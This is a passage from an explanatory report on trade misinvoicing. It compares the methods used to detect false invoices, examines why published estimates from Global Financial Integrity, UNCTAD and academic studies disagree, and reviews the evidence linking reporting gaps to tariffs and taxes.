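The mirror method cannot detect the over-invoiced machine from the earlier example because the importer and the supplier both declared $1.3 million. A price filter could catch it if customs had records of similar machines at around $1.0 million. The gravity model could also detect some matching false declarations because its prediction is based on trade between many other countries. Paz presents this as an advantage, but two firms that coordinate their declarations violate the assumption that exporters and importers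 misstate values independently. If such collusion is common for a product, it will also distort the prediction.

| | Data needed | Key assumption | Frauds it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror method** | Both countries' trade figures and a freight margin | The benchmark country's record is accurate, and no honest difference remains | Matching lies; opposite lies within one product; trade without a matching record |
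| **Mirror method "plus"** | Detailed customs data, preferably from both governments | Statisticians can find and remove the honest causes | Matching lies; part of any false quantity, if they apply weights |
| **Price filter** | Individual customs declarations | The goods are comparable and most declared prices are honest, or a reliable market price exists | Small price changes; false quantities; goods misdeclared at a plausible price |
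| **Price filter "plus"** | The same, with product descriptions, company data and expert advice | Experts can recognise an honest but unusual price | Small price changes; false quantities |
| **Gravity model** | Trade figures for many countries, with distances and other links between them | The model explains honest differences, and the two sides misstate values independently | Widespread matching lies; opposite lies within one product and pair of countries |

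Because these weaknesses differ, a product flagged by two methods deserves more attention than one flagged by a single method. The WCO found that estimates of total misinvoicing from the mirror method and the price filter did not agree well, and that even one method applied to the same data gave widely different totals under different assumptions. UNCTAD expects the mirror method to give the higher figure because its gaps include statistical errors as well as false prices. None of the methods is likely to catch two firms that agree to overstate the price of a custom-built machine by 5 percent.

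## How large is it, and why do the estimates disagree?

Nobody knows how much value traders move through misinvoicing. The largest published totals reach trillions of dollars a year, but they measure gaps between trade records, and researchers disagree about how much of those gaps comes from fraud. One estimate for a country can be several times as large as another, and some estimates differ even on the direction in which value moved.

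### The published totals

The best-known figures come from Global Financial Integrity, which has published regional reports covering 2013 to 2022. Its *Trade-related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Asia (2013–2022)* (2026) reports that the region's value gap rose from $824 billion in 2013 to $1.69 trillion in 2022. China's gaps came to $6.96 trillion over the decade, well over half of the region's total. For Latin America and the Caribbean, its *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in the Western Hemisphere (2013–2022)* (2026) gives $473.2 billion in 2022 and $3.64 trillion over the decade, nearly 60 percent of it in Mexico and Brazil.

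Global Financial Integrity's *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in Africa, 2013-2022* puts the Sub-Saharan figure for 2022 at $152.9 billion. Its *Trade-related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Europe (2013–2022)* (2026) reports gaps of more than $1 trillion each for Turkey and Poland over the ten years.

In September 2026, the Spanish news site Diario Sabemos reported the group's figure for all developing countries as $3.2 trillion a year, after a rise of more than 80 percent between 2013 and 2022 (*El fraude en la facturación comercial crece un 80% en una década*, 2026). The regional reports are consistent with this, since their 2022 figures for Asia, the Western Hemisphere and Sub-Saharan Africa add up to $2.3 trillion, which leaves about $0.9 trillion for developing Europe and the remaining countries.

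The group's previous global figure was half as large. Global Financial Integrity's *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in 134 Developing Countries 2009-2018* estimated gaps of $1.6 trillion in 2018 in trade with all partners, of which $835 billion was in trade with 36 advanced economies. The two series are not comparable. If the new total grew by just over 80 percent to reach $3.2 trillion in 2022, it started at about $1.75 trillion in 2013, which is already more than the old figure for 2018. Some of the apparent doubling between 2018 and 2022 therefore comes from a change in coverage, data or method.

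The United Nations has no world total for misinvoicing. UNCTAD's *Illicit financial flows* gives experimental estimates of "tax and commercial" illicit flows, which include misinvoicing. These flows were estimated at 5 to 30 percent of official goods trade in many African pilot countries, and at more than 8 percent of GDP in Namibia in 2022. Fourteen countries, twelve of them in Africa, have tested methods for measuring them, and Ghana, Namibia and Zambia are still refining their results. The UN received its first official estimates of illicit flows in 2023, but those cover money from criminal activities.

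| | Coverage | Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global Financial Integrity, as reported by Diario Sabemos** | Developing countries, all partners | 2022 | $3.2 trillion | Value gaps |
| **Global Financial Integrity** | Developing Asia, all partners | 2022 | $1.69 trillion | Value gaps |
| **Global Financial Integrity** | Latin America and the Caribbean, all partners | 2022 | $473.2 billion | Value gaps |
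| **Global Financial Integrity** | Sub-Saharan Africa, all partners | 2022 | $152.9 billion | Value gaps |
| **Global Financial Integrity** | 134 developing countries, all partners | 2018 | $1.6 trillion | Value gaps |
| **UNCTAD** | Many African pilot countries | Varies | 5–30% of goods trade | Tax and commercial illicit flows, experimental |

Most estimates are for Africa, and they differ widely. For 2010, a panel that reported to African finance ministers put the outflow through misinvoicing at $40 billion for the whole continent, while Global Financial Integrity put it at $55 billion for Sub-Saharan Africa alone. Dragomirescu-Gaina and Elia cite a 2020 UNCTAD estimate that $88.6 billion a year, about 3.7 percent of GDP, left Africa between 2013 and 2015, but that figure covers illicit capital movements in general. Global Financial Integrity now gives an average of $113 billion a year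 for Sub-Saharan Africa, more than twice the $30 billion to $52 billion it quotes from earlier studies of African trade.

### Why the newest totals are so high

The definition explains a good deal, because Global Financial Integrity counts the size of each gap and ignores its direction, so opposite gaps don't cancel out. The $1.69 trillion for Asia would therefore be much the same even if every dollar of value that left the region through one product had come back through another.

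The Asian total also seems to count some gaps twice. The ten largest country totals for the decade add up to $11.7 trillion, roughly the same as the sum of the yearly regional figures. This suggests that the regional figure is a simple sum of the countries' figures, in which case a gap between China's records and Thailand's appears once under each country. If the global total adds the regions the same way, it also counts a gap between China's records and Brazil's twice.

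The growth of the gaps is weak evidence that fraud has become more common. If records always differed by a fifth, the gap would double whenever trade doubled, and it would also grow when prices rose. Global Financial Integrity attributes the near-doubling in developing Europe partly to the region's expanding trade and thinks high energy prices contributed to the record gap in 2022.

The similarity between countries is more puzzling. The average gap is 20.3 percent of trade in developing Asia, 20.6 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 23 percent in developing Europe. Among individual countries, it is 24.9 percent in China, 25.6 percent in the Philippines, 25.8 percent in Poland and 27 percent in Mexico. China has strict currency controls, while Poland does most of its trade inside the European Union, where there are no customs duties and money moves freely. A Polish trader therefore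 has much less to gain from a false invoice than a Chinese trader does.

Global Financial Integrity says the clustering in developing Europe may reflect weaknesses in how the whole region monitors trade. Another possible explanation is that any two countries' records tend to differ by about this much when compared product by product, because of indirect shipments, mismatched product codes and the other honest causes. Nitsch supports this explanation by citing Kellenberg and Levinson's finding that the patterns in the gaps hardly differ between developing and developed countries. Tandon and Rao's figure for trade among developed countries, 9.5 percent of exports, is evidence against it, although they adjusted for freight differently. The best test would be to apply the new method to trade among rich countries. If the gap there were also a fifth, most of the developing countries' gap would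 probably have causes other than misinvoicing.

Global Financial Integrity describes its figures as conservative and probably a lower bound, because it drops records that have no counterpart in the partner's data and leaves out services, cash smuggling and hawala. These omissions make the totals smaller, but they don't make them a lower bound on misinvoicing, because the totals still include legitimate differences of unknown size. The organization also argues that gaps which persist for ten years are strongly indicative of misinvoicing. Persistence is weak evidence, since a port that receives other countries' goods, or a trading house that buys copper on paper, distorts the records every year.

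### Seven commodities

The most detailed argument about these methods concerns Ndikumana's 2016 study for UNCTAD. It compared trade records for seven pairs of a country and a commodity, and concluded that there was substantial misinvoicing in all seven. UNCTAD reissued the study that December after objections from South Africa. Forstater (2017), in *Gaps in Trade Data ≠ Criminal Money Laundering*, set the two versions side by side:

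| Exports | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **South African gold** | $78.2 billion under-invoiced | $57.1 billion under-invoiced |
| **South African silver and platinum** | $24 billion under-invoiced | Unchanged |
| **South African iron ore** | $0.6 billion under-invoiced | Unchanged |
| **Zambian copper** | $17.3 billion over-invoiced | $14.5 billion under-invoiced |
| **Chilean copper** | $44.4 billion over-invoiced | Unchanged |
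| **Ivorian cocoa** | $3.7 billion under-invoiced | Unchanged |
| **Nigerian oil** | $89.7 billion over-invoiced | Unchanged |

The estimates cover different periods, mostly from the 1990s or 2000 to 2014. The critics argued that the records would differ by amounts like these even if traders in these goods were honest.

### South African gold and platinum

Ndikumana's original study concluded that virtually all of South Africa's gold exports left the country unreported, but this result came from a difference in how countries classified the gold. Statisticians call gold "monetary" if a central bank or similar authority holds it as a reserve asset, and "non-monetary" otherwise. Until 2011, South Africa recorded most of its gold exports as monetary, while the countries that bought the bars recorded them as non-monetary. Ndikumana compared only the non-monetary figures, so South Africa appeared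 to export almost no gold while its partners reported importing billions of dollars' worth.

Eunomix, a consultancy hired by South Africa's Chamber of Mines, found that the country's official statistics accounted for three-quarters of the gap. Eunomix was working for the companies the study had accused, but its main point was easy to check in published figures, and the South African Revenue Service had made the same objection.

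Ndikumana replied that monetary and non-monetary gold are not comparable and should not be added together. Forstater answered that the two are not physically different, since a gold bar can change category without changing at all. Britain moved its gold trade from one category to the other in 2011, which raised its recorded imports from outside the EU by 10 percent. Forstater's argument is stronger, because the accusation was that exporters had failed to report the gold, and gold that South Africa recorded in a different category had been reported.

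That leaves a quarter of the original estimate, or almost $20 billion. Forstater (2017), in *Illicit Financial Flows and Trade Misinvoicing*, describes Eunomix's suggestion that this remainder may be gold from other countries that South African refineries processed and sold on, which buyers then recorded as South African. This explanation is plausible but is not a measurement, so some of the remainder could still be misinvoiced gold.

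The revised study limited the gold estimate to the years up to 2010, but it did not combine the two categories. It also left the platinum estimate unchanged, although part of that gap came from missing data. The UN's Comtrade database contains no South African platinum exports for 2000 or 2002, while the revenue service's statistics show normal exports in both years. Ndikumana's calculation treated the missing exports as under-invoicing worth several billion dollars. Forstater points out that this implies the industry went from obeying the law to smuggling on a huge scale and back within a year or so, without anybody noticing. Eunomix thought the remaining gap might come from Zimbabwean platinum refined in South Africa.

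Eunomix also argued that fraud on this scale would have shown up in the accounts of the mining companies, most of which are listed on the stock exchange. This is less convincing than the evidence about classification, because money that managers hide from the tax authorities may well be missing from the published accounts too. Still, it would be hard to hide tens of billions of dollars from shareholders for years.

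### Zambian copper and the port of Rotterdam

Zambia's trade statistics show more than half of the country's exports going to Switzerland between 2008 and 2011. Swiss statistics, however, show imports from Zambia about 6,000 times smaller than the exports Zambia reported. Brülhart, Dihel and Kukenova, whom Nitsch quotes, conclude that Zambia recorded copper shipped to other countries as exports to Switzerland because the companies trading it have their headquarters there.

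Suppose Zambia exports $10 million of copper and records it as going to Switzerland, but the ship unloads in Germany. Germany records a $10 million import from Zambia, and Switzerland records nothing. Comparing the records country by country then shows $10 million of over-invoiced exports to Switzerland and $10 million of under-invoiced exports to Germany. If the researcher adds the two with their signs, the total is correctly zero.

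Ndikumana accepted in the revised study that the Swiss figures reflected commodity trading, and removed Switzerland from the calculation. In the example, this removes the false over-invoicing but keeps the equally false under-invoicing, so an honest shipment appears to be $10 million of fraud. The actual estimate changed in the same way, from $17.3 billion of over-invoicing to $14.5 billion of under-invoicing. Forstater notes that Ndikumana had argued elsewhere that errors in recording destinations cancel out in a country's total trade. That argument was sound, but it requires keeping the Swiss figures in the total.

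None of this rules out misinvoicing by Zambia's copper exporters. The re-invoicing in LeBlanc's example of under-priced copper also uses a Swiss company that appears on the invoice but never receives the metal. A trading house that earns a normal margin and a shell company that keeps 40 percent of the value look the same in the trade records, so telling them apart would require looking at the contracts.

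Goods passing through Rotterdam and Antwerp cause a similar distortion, which statisticians call the "Rotterdam effect", because exporters often record the Netherlands or Belgium as the destination. Ndikumana found that Chile, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire over-invoiced their exports to the Netherlands and under-invoiced their exports to other EU countries, most notably Germany. Nitsch considers this pattern highly indicative of the Rotterdam effect. If it were deliberate misinvoicing instead, exporters in all three countries would have been overstating their sales to the Netherlands while understating their sales to nearby countries, and it is hard to see what they would have gained.

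### Freight and storage

In the remaining cases, the gap was small compared with the trade, and the freight assumption mattered more. Ndikumana allowed 10 percent for freight and insurance on all goods. In Forstater's example, iron ore sells for $60 a tonne at a Chinese port after a voyage that costs $9 a tonne, so its true export price is $51. Adding 10 percent to $51 gives only $56.10, and the $3.90 shortfall looks like under-invoicing of about 8 percent.

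For copper, by contrast, the 10 percent rule overstates shipping costs. A tonne sells for about $5,000, and shipping it costs tens of dollars. If the voyage costs $50, the copper is valued at $5,050 on arrival, but under the 10 percent rule its expected value is $5,500. The exporter therefore appears to have over-invoiced by 9 percent of the export price. This could explain much of the supposed over-invoicing of Chilean copper, although Forstater does not calculate how much.

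South African iron ore switched from apparent under-invoicing to apparent over-invoicing in the years after 2009, when shipping costs fell sharply and the ore price fell more gradually. Cheaper freight would have this effect without any change in the invoices. If fraud were the cause, many exporters and buyers would have had to renegotiate their secret agreements at about the same time.

The evidence on Ivorian cocoa is less clear. The gap was about 8 percent of the value. Warehouses in Amsterdam grade, clean, blend and fumigate the beans before chocolate makers receive them, which adds to their price. Forstater asks whether the gap reflects these services or customs fraud, but she does not say what the services cost, so either explanation could be right.

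### "Too large" to be an error

Ndikumana and UNCTAD answered the critics partly by pointing to the size of the gaps. Ndikumana said that their "sheer magnitude" suggested a real problem. Janvier Nkurunziza, who headed commodity research at UNCTAD, said they were too large to result from human error or differences in method. The revised study dismissed other explanations, such as higher transport costs, as implausible.

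Forstater calls this reasoning circular, and the South African case supports her. The gold estimate was among the largest of the seven, but most of it came from a difference in classification. A single rule that misplaces an entire export industry can create a bigger gap than any plausible amount of fraud. If anything, a very large gap is a reason to check for such a rule first, because customs officers, competitors and tax inspectors are more likely to notice an industry that reports almost nothing than one that understates its prices by 5 percent.

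Eunomix published its final report in August 2017, and the Chamber of Mines asked UNCTAD to withdraw the study. UNCTAD defended the study's purpose in a tweet, saying that it stood by its "landmark" work and that it was vital to draw attention to lost revenue, but the tweet did not address the gold statistics. UNCTAD came much closer to the critics' position in its later manual, where it called the assumption behind the basic mirror method highly unlikely and told statisticians to rule out honest causes first.

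### How Global Financial Integrity changed its estimates

Global Financial Integrity was slower to concede that its method had problems, but it made larger changes in 2017. In 2009, the economists Clemens Fuest and Nadine Riedel criticised estimates of this kind in a review for the British government. Global Financial Integrity asked the government to withdraw the review and called its own figures "unimpeachable". In 2017, it acknowledged that country-by-country estimates for Zambia and South Africa were "of little practical use" because of the way they recorded the destinations of their copper and gold.

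For these two countries, the group began comparing total exports with the whole world's records, so that errors about the destination cancel out. It also added a low estimate that avoids double counting in trade between developing countries. Forstater compared the results with the group's 2015 report for the same years, 2004 to 2013. South Africa's average fell from $21 billion a year to $7 billion, and Zambia's from $3 billion to $160 million. The estimate for Africa as a whole fell from $60 billion to $32 billion, even though a switch in the opposite direction raised the figures for Sudan, Algeria and Egypt.

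India's estimate fell by 85 percent for another reason. The group had counted large gold exports to Switzerland as misinvoiced, then discovered that official statistics had recorded them.

These revisions reversed some widely repeated conclusions. Campaigners often said that illicit outflows made Africa a net creditor to the rest of the world. In the 2017 figures, outflows from Sub-Saharan Africa were about 2 percent of its GDP, and apparent inflows were somewhat higher. Global Financial Integrity has since returned to the claim that Africa is a net creditor, arguing that the continent's accumulated flight capital exceeds its foreign debt. Its new value gaps cannot support that claim because they are absolute differences, which do not show whether value moved into or out of Africa.

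The estimates for South Africa have also risen again. The latest report gives gaps of $478 billion for 2013 to 2022, or $47.8 billion a year. The same organisation has now published yearly averages of $21 billion, $7 billion and $47.8 billion. The last figure covers later years and adds up gaps in both directions, so it does not strictly contradict the others. The old rule about monetary gold cannot explain much of it, because that rule ended in 2011. But someone who saw the three figures in newspapers could not tell that they measured different things.

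An earlier set of revisions was similar. According to Nitsch's 2016 comparison of Global Financial Integrity's reports, the group estimated total illicit flows from developing countries in 2003 at $569 billion in its 2008 report but $297 billion in its 2014 report, mostly because it changed how it estimated flows outside trade. The estimate for the most recent year stayed at around $1 trillion across reports because each new one lowered the estimates for early years and showed steep growth since then.

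Raymond Baker of Global Financial Integrity has argued that the disagreement matters little, because the problem is severe on any of the estimates and knowing which one is right would not change policy. This is reasonable for broad measures such as making companies disclose their owners, but less persuasive for a customs service with few auditors, which would have wasted its time looking for South Africa's missing gold. Forstater adds that campaigners have used the high figures to argue for shifting attention from crime and corruption to misinvoicing, and that the figures do not justify this.

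### Whether opposite gaps should cancel

Before 2017, the group's main method left apparent inflows out of its estimates of outflows. If a country's records suggested $10 million of outflow to one partner and $10 million of inflow from another, the group counted a total outflow of $10 million, not zero. It argued that subtracting inflows would be like calculating "net crime".

The comparison works if two separate frauds caused the gaps. An importer who moves $0.3 million abroad has broken the law, even if another importer evades duty. The comparison fails if one honest shipment caused both gaps, as with the copper that Zambia recorded under Switzerland. Counting only one of those gaps makes the honest shipment look like a crime.

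Letting positive and negative gaps cancel out can hide real fraud, while ignoring their signs can suggest fraud where there is none. The right choice for a product depends on whether the two gaps come from the same goods. Researchers could find this out for a metal with few producers and buyers, but not for the millions of product records in a global study.

The 2017 report added the inflows, which earlier reports had ignored, to the outflows. This treats both directions alike, but it counts an honestly invoiced shipment recorded under the wrong country twice.

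### China and Hong Kong

China has the largest gap of any developing country, so an error in its figures greatly affects the world total. When Global Financial Integrity estimated that China had lost $3.75 trillion to illicit flows, Kessler and Borst (2013) replied that trade through Hong Kong was the main cause of the gap between Chinese and American records. Chinese exporters sell a great deal through Hong Kong, and the United States records the goods as Chinese when they arrive. According to Nitsch, Kessler and Borst found that including re-exports from Hong Kong cuts the estimate of Chinese misinvoicing to about a quarter.

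Global Financial Integrity later adjusted its data for trade through Hong Kong, so its new figure of $6.96 trillion should not be divided by four as well. But goods shipped through Hong Kong were not necessarily priced honestly. Global Financial Integrity lists Hong Kong and Singapore among the financial centres that can act as intermediaries in misinvoicing, and an exporter could leave part of its earnings in a Hong Kong company. Kessler and Borst's correction removes the goods that only seemed to be missing, but it cannot show what the Hong Kong intermediaries did with their margin.

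### Two estimates for one country

Nitsch collected pairs of estimates for several countries. One estimate in each pair comes from Global Financial Integrity's 2015 report, by Kar and Spanjers. The other comes from Ndikumana or, for Turkey, from Yalta and Demir (2010). The table gives yearly averages. In Ndikumana's figures, a minus sign means that exports were over-invoiced.

| | Other study | Global Financial Integrity, 2004–2013 |
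|---|---|---|
| **Côte d'Ivoire, exports** | $0.2 billion (cocoa only) | −$0.9 billion |
| **Nigeria, exports** | −$4.7 billion (oil only) | −$3.9 billion |
| **South Africa, exports** | $6.9 billion (four minerals only) | $8.6 billion |
| **Zambia, exports** | −$0.9 billion (copper only) | −$3.8 billion |
| **Turkey, all trade** | $8.1 billion | $50.0 billion |

The Turkish estimates differ by a factor of six, and those for Côte d'Ivoire have opposite signs. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the studies cover different periods and most of Ndikumana's figures are for a single product. Turkey's trade was also much larger in 2004–2013 than in the 1990s, when Yalta and Demir's period began. Still, estimates that differ sixfold give a government little idea of how large its problem is.

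Two estimates can agree because they share an error. The two South African estimates are fairly close, but both compare South Africa's export records with its partners' records, and both include years in which South Africa classified most of its gold exports differently from its partners. Their agreement therefore doesn't confirm either of them. Nitsch concludes that results in this field depend so heavily on assumptions that believing them is largely a matter of faith.

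That verdict seems right for the global totals but too harsh for some narrower studies. Celâsun and Rodrik's estimate for Turkey in the 1980s also uses mirror statistics, but it measures a change over time in one country, which honest differences in recording cannot explain if they stay constant. The critics have shown that particular large estimates were wrong and that the general method cannot separate fraud from bookkeeping, but not that misinvoicing is rare. Forstater says plainly that the problem is real.

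### What to call a value gap

Global Financial Integrity uses its own figures in different ways. In the introduction to its Asian report, it states that gaps are best treated as "risk indicators", not as measurements of criminal proceeds. A few pages later, it calls the same gaps a "hemorrhage of capital" and says that for every $4 of goods the Philippines traded, more than $1 never properly entered the official financial system. Its data show only that the Philippines and its partners recorded different values.

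The following cases use the $1.0 million machine again, with a 10 percent duty and no freight costs.

| | Value gap | Value falsely declared | Net value leaving the importer's country | Duty lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Importer declares $1.3 million through its own intermediary; supplier declares $1.0 million** | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | None; importer overpays $30,000 |
| **Importer and supplier both declare $1.3 million** | None | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | None; importer overpays $30,000 |
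| **Importer declares $0.7 million and pays the rest from home through hawala; supplier declares $1.0 million** | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | None | $30,000 |
| **Both are honest, but the supplier's country records another destination** | $1.0 million | None | None | None |

The largest gap in the table comes from the only honestly invoiced sale, and one of the two sales that move money out of the country leaves no gap. A gap is therefore a reason to examine a product or trading partner. "Trade at risk" is an acceptable name for the shipments behind a gap, as long as nobody reads the gap as the amount of fraud.

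To attribute a gap to fraud, an investigator has to rule out the honest causes and show that someone knew the declaration was false. Attributing it to capital flight also requires knowing which way the value went and how the parties settled the hidden part of the price. The third importer in the table committed fraud but moved no net capital out of the country.

Lost tax is usually much smaller than the gap. Global Financial Integrity's *Trade Integrity* (2024) estimates that governments of developing countries lose revenue equal to about 18 percent of the misinvoiced total. At that rate, the earlier figure of $1.6 trillion would mean about $290 billion in lost revenue a year, but only if the whole gap were fraud. The group adds that the entire misinvoiced amount is frequently lost to the national economy, which is true of the first two importers in the table but not of the third, who cheated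 only the treasury.

*Trade Integrity* also defines misinvoicing as deliberately pricing goods outside an expected range. A price filter flags prices outside such a range, but the $1.6 trillion figure given with that definition comes from mirror statistics, which contain neither an expected range nor evidence of intent.

Public reports of these figures often omit these distinctions. allAfrica reported that Nigeria "lost" $77.7 billion to trade-related illicit flows between 2013 and 2022. Ndikumana's earlier study, which also compared trade records, estimated that Nigerian exporters over-invoiced their oil by $89.7 billion between 1996 and 2014. Over-invoiced exports bring money into a country, so if that estimate were right, Nigeria would have gained foreign currency from the false invoices.

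## Does misinvoicing follow taxes and capital controls?

The dispute over Ndikumana's seven commodities was about how large a gap could be without fraud. Kellenberg and Levinson (2016), in *The trade data gap*, suggested looking instead at where gaps occur. There is no reason to expect misplaced decimal points or goods in transit to vary with a country's tariffs or the honesty of its officials, but there is reason to expect false invoices to. A gap that varies with the gain from false invoicing is therefore evidence of deliberate misreporting, even if nobody knows how much of the gap is fraud.

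Suppose a country buys fans and radios from the same partner, by the same route, and charges 5 percent duty on fans and 30 percent on radios. The partner records exports of 100 for each product, while the importing country records 104 for fans and 88 for radios. Freight or clerical errors could explain either figure, but they should affect both products similarly, so the most likely reason for the difference of 16 between fans and radios is the difference in duty.

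This test shows whether traders respond to an incentive but not how much they misstate in total. If importers also took another 5 off every declaration whatever the duty, the two figures would be 99 and 83, and the difference would still be 16. Honest discrepancies can also vary with the incentive, since poorer countries tend to have higher tariffs and may keep weaker records. The more convincing studies deal with this by following the same two countries over time or by comparing products within one country's trade.

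### Tariffs in 126 countries

For their full study, *Misreporting Trade* (2016), Kellenberg and Levinson used total trade between pairs of 126 countries from 2002 to 2012, which gave them about 86,000 yearly observations. They estimated how the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports changed with the importing country's average tariff. A lower ratio suggests importers declared less. The table shows the change in the ratio for each extra percentage point of tariff.

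| | Change in recorded imports relative to recorded exports |
|---|---|
| **No shared trade agreement, comparing different pairs of countries** | −3.4% |
| **No shared trade agreement, following each pair over time** | −1.2% |
| **The same, without the most extreme gaps** | −0.6% |
| **Shared trade agreement, following each pair over time** | No detectable change |

The second row is more reliable than the first because it leaves out permanent differences between countries. It implies that if a country raised its average tariff from 5 to 15 percent, recorded imports of 110 would fall to about 97 with no change in the exporter's figures. The last row is a useful check because members of a trade agreement charge each other low tariffs or none, so their importers have little duty to evade.

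Rich countries don't fully fit this pattern. Their misinvoicing responded to tariffs about three times as strongly as that of poorer countries, and the response persisted inside trade agreements. Kellenberg and Levinson suspect that multinational companies' transfer pricing is responsible, but they could not test this with their data.

The third row leaves out cases where one country recorded more than three times as much trade as the other. Kellenberg and Levinson guess that most very large gaps have innocent causes, so the lower estimate of 0.6 percent seems safer. The average tariff in the data was 4 percent. If the relationship held down to a zero tariff, importers outside trade agreements would be hiding roughly 2 to 5 percent of the value of their goods because of duties. Global Financial Integrity reports far larger value gaps, about a fifth of trade, but it adds up gaps product by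 product.

Tariffs, auditing, distance and the study's other measures together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in gaps across the whole data set. Traders appear to respond to tariffs, but most of the difference between two countries' records must come from something else.

Corruption had a larger estimated effect than auditing. When perceived corruption in an exporting country fell by one standard deviation, the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports fell by about 12 percent, consistent with exporters hiding less. A similar improvement in auditing and accounting standards lowered the ratio by about 4 percent. Both measures come from opinion surveys, and they are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. In one comparison between countries, better auditing seemed to go with more hidden exports. The corruption estimate shrinks to about a fifth of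 its size when the most extreme gaps between recorded imports and exports are excluded.

Studies using other methods have found the same link with tariffs. In *Misreported Trade*, Farhad, Jetter and colleagues (2018) gave each country a weight based on how closely its figures agreed with those of all its partners, rather than assuming that rich countries report correctly. They then used the weights to estimate the true value of each trade flow. In data for up to 160 countries from 1996 to 2015, higher tariffs and higher value-added taxes were each associated with more under-reporting of imports. In *Tariff Evasion, the Trade Gap, and Structural Trade*, Davies and Studnicka (2022) used worldwide product data for 2002 to 2019 and found results consistent with tariff evasion.

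Two countries' trade records can match even if their traders are not honest. Farhad and colleagues ranked Canada the most accurate reporter in 2015. But Kellenberg and Levinson note that since 1990, Canada and the United States have each used the other's import figures in place of their own export figures, so their records of that trade match because they come from the same data.

### Shipments to Madagascar

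Misclassification leaves the total value of trade unchanged, so it doesn't show up in total trade figures. Kellenberg and Levinson therefore regard their estimates as conservative, and evidence from Madagascar suggests that the amount of misclassification they miss could be large.

In *The use of detailed statistical data in customs reform*, Chalendard, Raballand and Rakotoarisoa first compared trade records to find products in which fraud seemed common. They also examined individual customs declarations, and Nitsch reports that they found considerable misinvoicing of rice by comparing declared prices with the world price. They estimated a revenue loss of at least 30 percent, almost half of it from misclassification, apparently into tax-exempt products such as fertilizers and books.

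This estimate still depends partly on comparing whole categories of goods. Anne, Chalendard and their co-authors avoided that problem by matching French and Malagasy records container by container. Because they had both declarations for the same goods, transit trade and mistaken destinations were much less of a concern.

The discrepancies reduced tariff revenue by 24 percent, whereas random errors should raise and lower revenue by about the same amount. Larger shipments were more at risk, and only five importers accounted for most of the loss. Most of the discrepancies were small, however, and many importers made errors that increased the duty they paid. A typical importer in Madagascar may therefore be careless but honest, while a few large ones evade a great deal of duty. National averages could look the same in a country where every importer cheated a little.

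The 24 percent estimate covers tariffs on shipments from France, while the 30 percent estimate covers duties and import value-added tax on all non-oil trade, so the two are not directly comparable.

### Chinese exports to the United States

Trade between China and the United States can be used to study misinvoicing at both borders, because traders have different reasons to lie at each. *Avoidance Behaviors of Exporters and Importers* (Ferrantino, Liu and Wang, 2009) compared the two countries' records of roughly 3,500 to 4,000 products a year from 2002 to 2008. It counted only direct shipments, so goods re-exported through Hong Kong did not affect the results. The United States generally recorded more imports from China than China recorded exports to the United States.

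China charges value-added tax at up to 17 percent and refunds some or all of it when goods leave the country. If an exporter pays 17 percent and gets back 13, the remaining 4 percent works like an export tax, and the exporter saves money by declaring a lower value. The government often changed its refund rates during these years, for example to discourage polluting industries or reduce trade disputes. Ferrantino and colleagues could therefore see how a product's gap changed when its tax changed.

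For each percentage point of tax that China did not refund, recorded US imports rose by about 3.7 percent relative to China's recorded exports. The effect was about 4.1 percent for ordinary exports but only 1 percent for processing exports, which are made from materials that enter China duty-free. Chinese customs supervised processing trade more strictly, and an exporter who declared less than the value of its imported materials would have attracted attention. The weaker effect where underreporting was harder is good evidence that the gap was deliberate.

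The published version, *Evasion Behaviors of Exporters and Importers* (2012), estimates that exporters avoided $6.5 billion of Chinese value-added tax over the seven years. It attributes about two-thirds of the gap between the two countries' records to this under-reporting, a much larger share than incentives explained in Kellenberg and Levinson's worldwide data.

There was also some evidence that American importers evaded duties. In the 2009 version, each extra percentage point of US tariff lowered recorded imports by about 1.8 percent, though the estimate is imprecise. The published version puts the lost tariff revenue at $2 billion. This evasion lowered the US import figure, which hid part of the gap that Chinese exporters had created.

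A much larger change in incentives came in 2018, when the United States began raising tariffs on Chinese goods. The gap between the two countries' records of this trade had been fairly stable until then, according to Clark and Wong (2021) in a Federal Reserve note. Afterwards, US recorded imports from China fell more sharply than China's recorded exports to the United States. This had narrowed the gap by $88 billion by the end of 2020, according to an analysis in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog.

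To find the causes, the analysis compared goods affected by the US tariffs, by changes in Chinese tax refunds, by both and by neither. It attributed $55 billion of the fall to evasion of US tariffs and $12 billion to higher refunds, which gave Chinese exporters less reason to under-report. This leaves $21 billion unexplained. The comparison assumes that the four groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, but the timing and direction are what one would expect from tariff evasion. The figures end in 2020, so they don't cover later tariff increases.

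### Sales between related companies

In Ferrantino and colleagues' data, about a quarter of US imports from China were sales between related companies, such as a subsidiary and its parent. Tax gave American companies another reason to misstate prices in these sales. US profit tax was generally higher than the Chinese tax on foreign-owned firms, so an American company could save tax by overpaying its Chinese affiliate for goods.

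The records are consistent with this at low tariffs. Products traded wholly between related companies had a larger gap than other products, with the US figure higher, until the tariff reached about 6 percent, and a smaller gap above that. But in Ferrantino and colleagues' model, a 35 percent profit tax makes overstating imports worthwhile up to a tariff of about 54 percent, so something else was probably leading related companies to declare lower values.

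Ferrantino and colleagues suggest the First Sale Rule as a possible legal explanation for the gap. When goods passed through several sellers before reaching the American importer, the rule let the importer declare the price of the first sale instead of the higher price it had paid. A multinational company could easily arrange its sales to use the rule, and it saved more when the tariff was higher. The resulting gap would grow with the tariff, just as it would with fraud, but the declarations would be legal. Some of the $55 billion that the later analysis attributes to evasion could also be lawful, if importers used the rule more as tariffs rose.

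Trade records are a poor guide to profit shifting, because a company that reports the same distorted price to both customs authorities creates no gap between the two countries' records. Bernard, Jensen and Schott, whom Ferrantino and colleagues cite, studied the transfer prices of US-based multinationals directly. They estimated that these prices led the United States to over-report its imports from China by about $1.7 billion in 2004. That is small compared with the discrepancy in direct trade, which reached $39 billion in 2007.

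### Capital controls and the parallel premium

If traders use false invoices to get around capital controls, over-invoiced imports and under-invoiced exports should both increase when controls are tighter or the parallel premium is higher. The two main cross-country studies each found only half of this pattern.

| | Higher parallel premium (Buehn and Eichler) | More open capital account (Patnaik and colleagues) |
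|---|---|---|
| **Over-invoiced imports** | Increase | No detectable change |
| **Under-invoiced exports** | No detectable change | Decrease |

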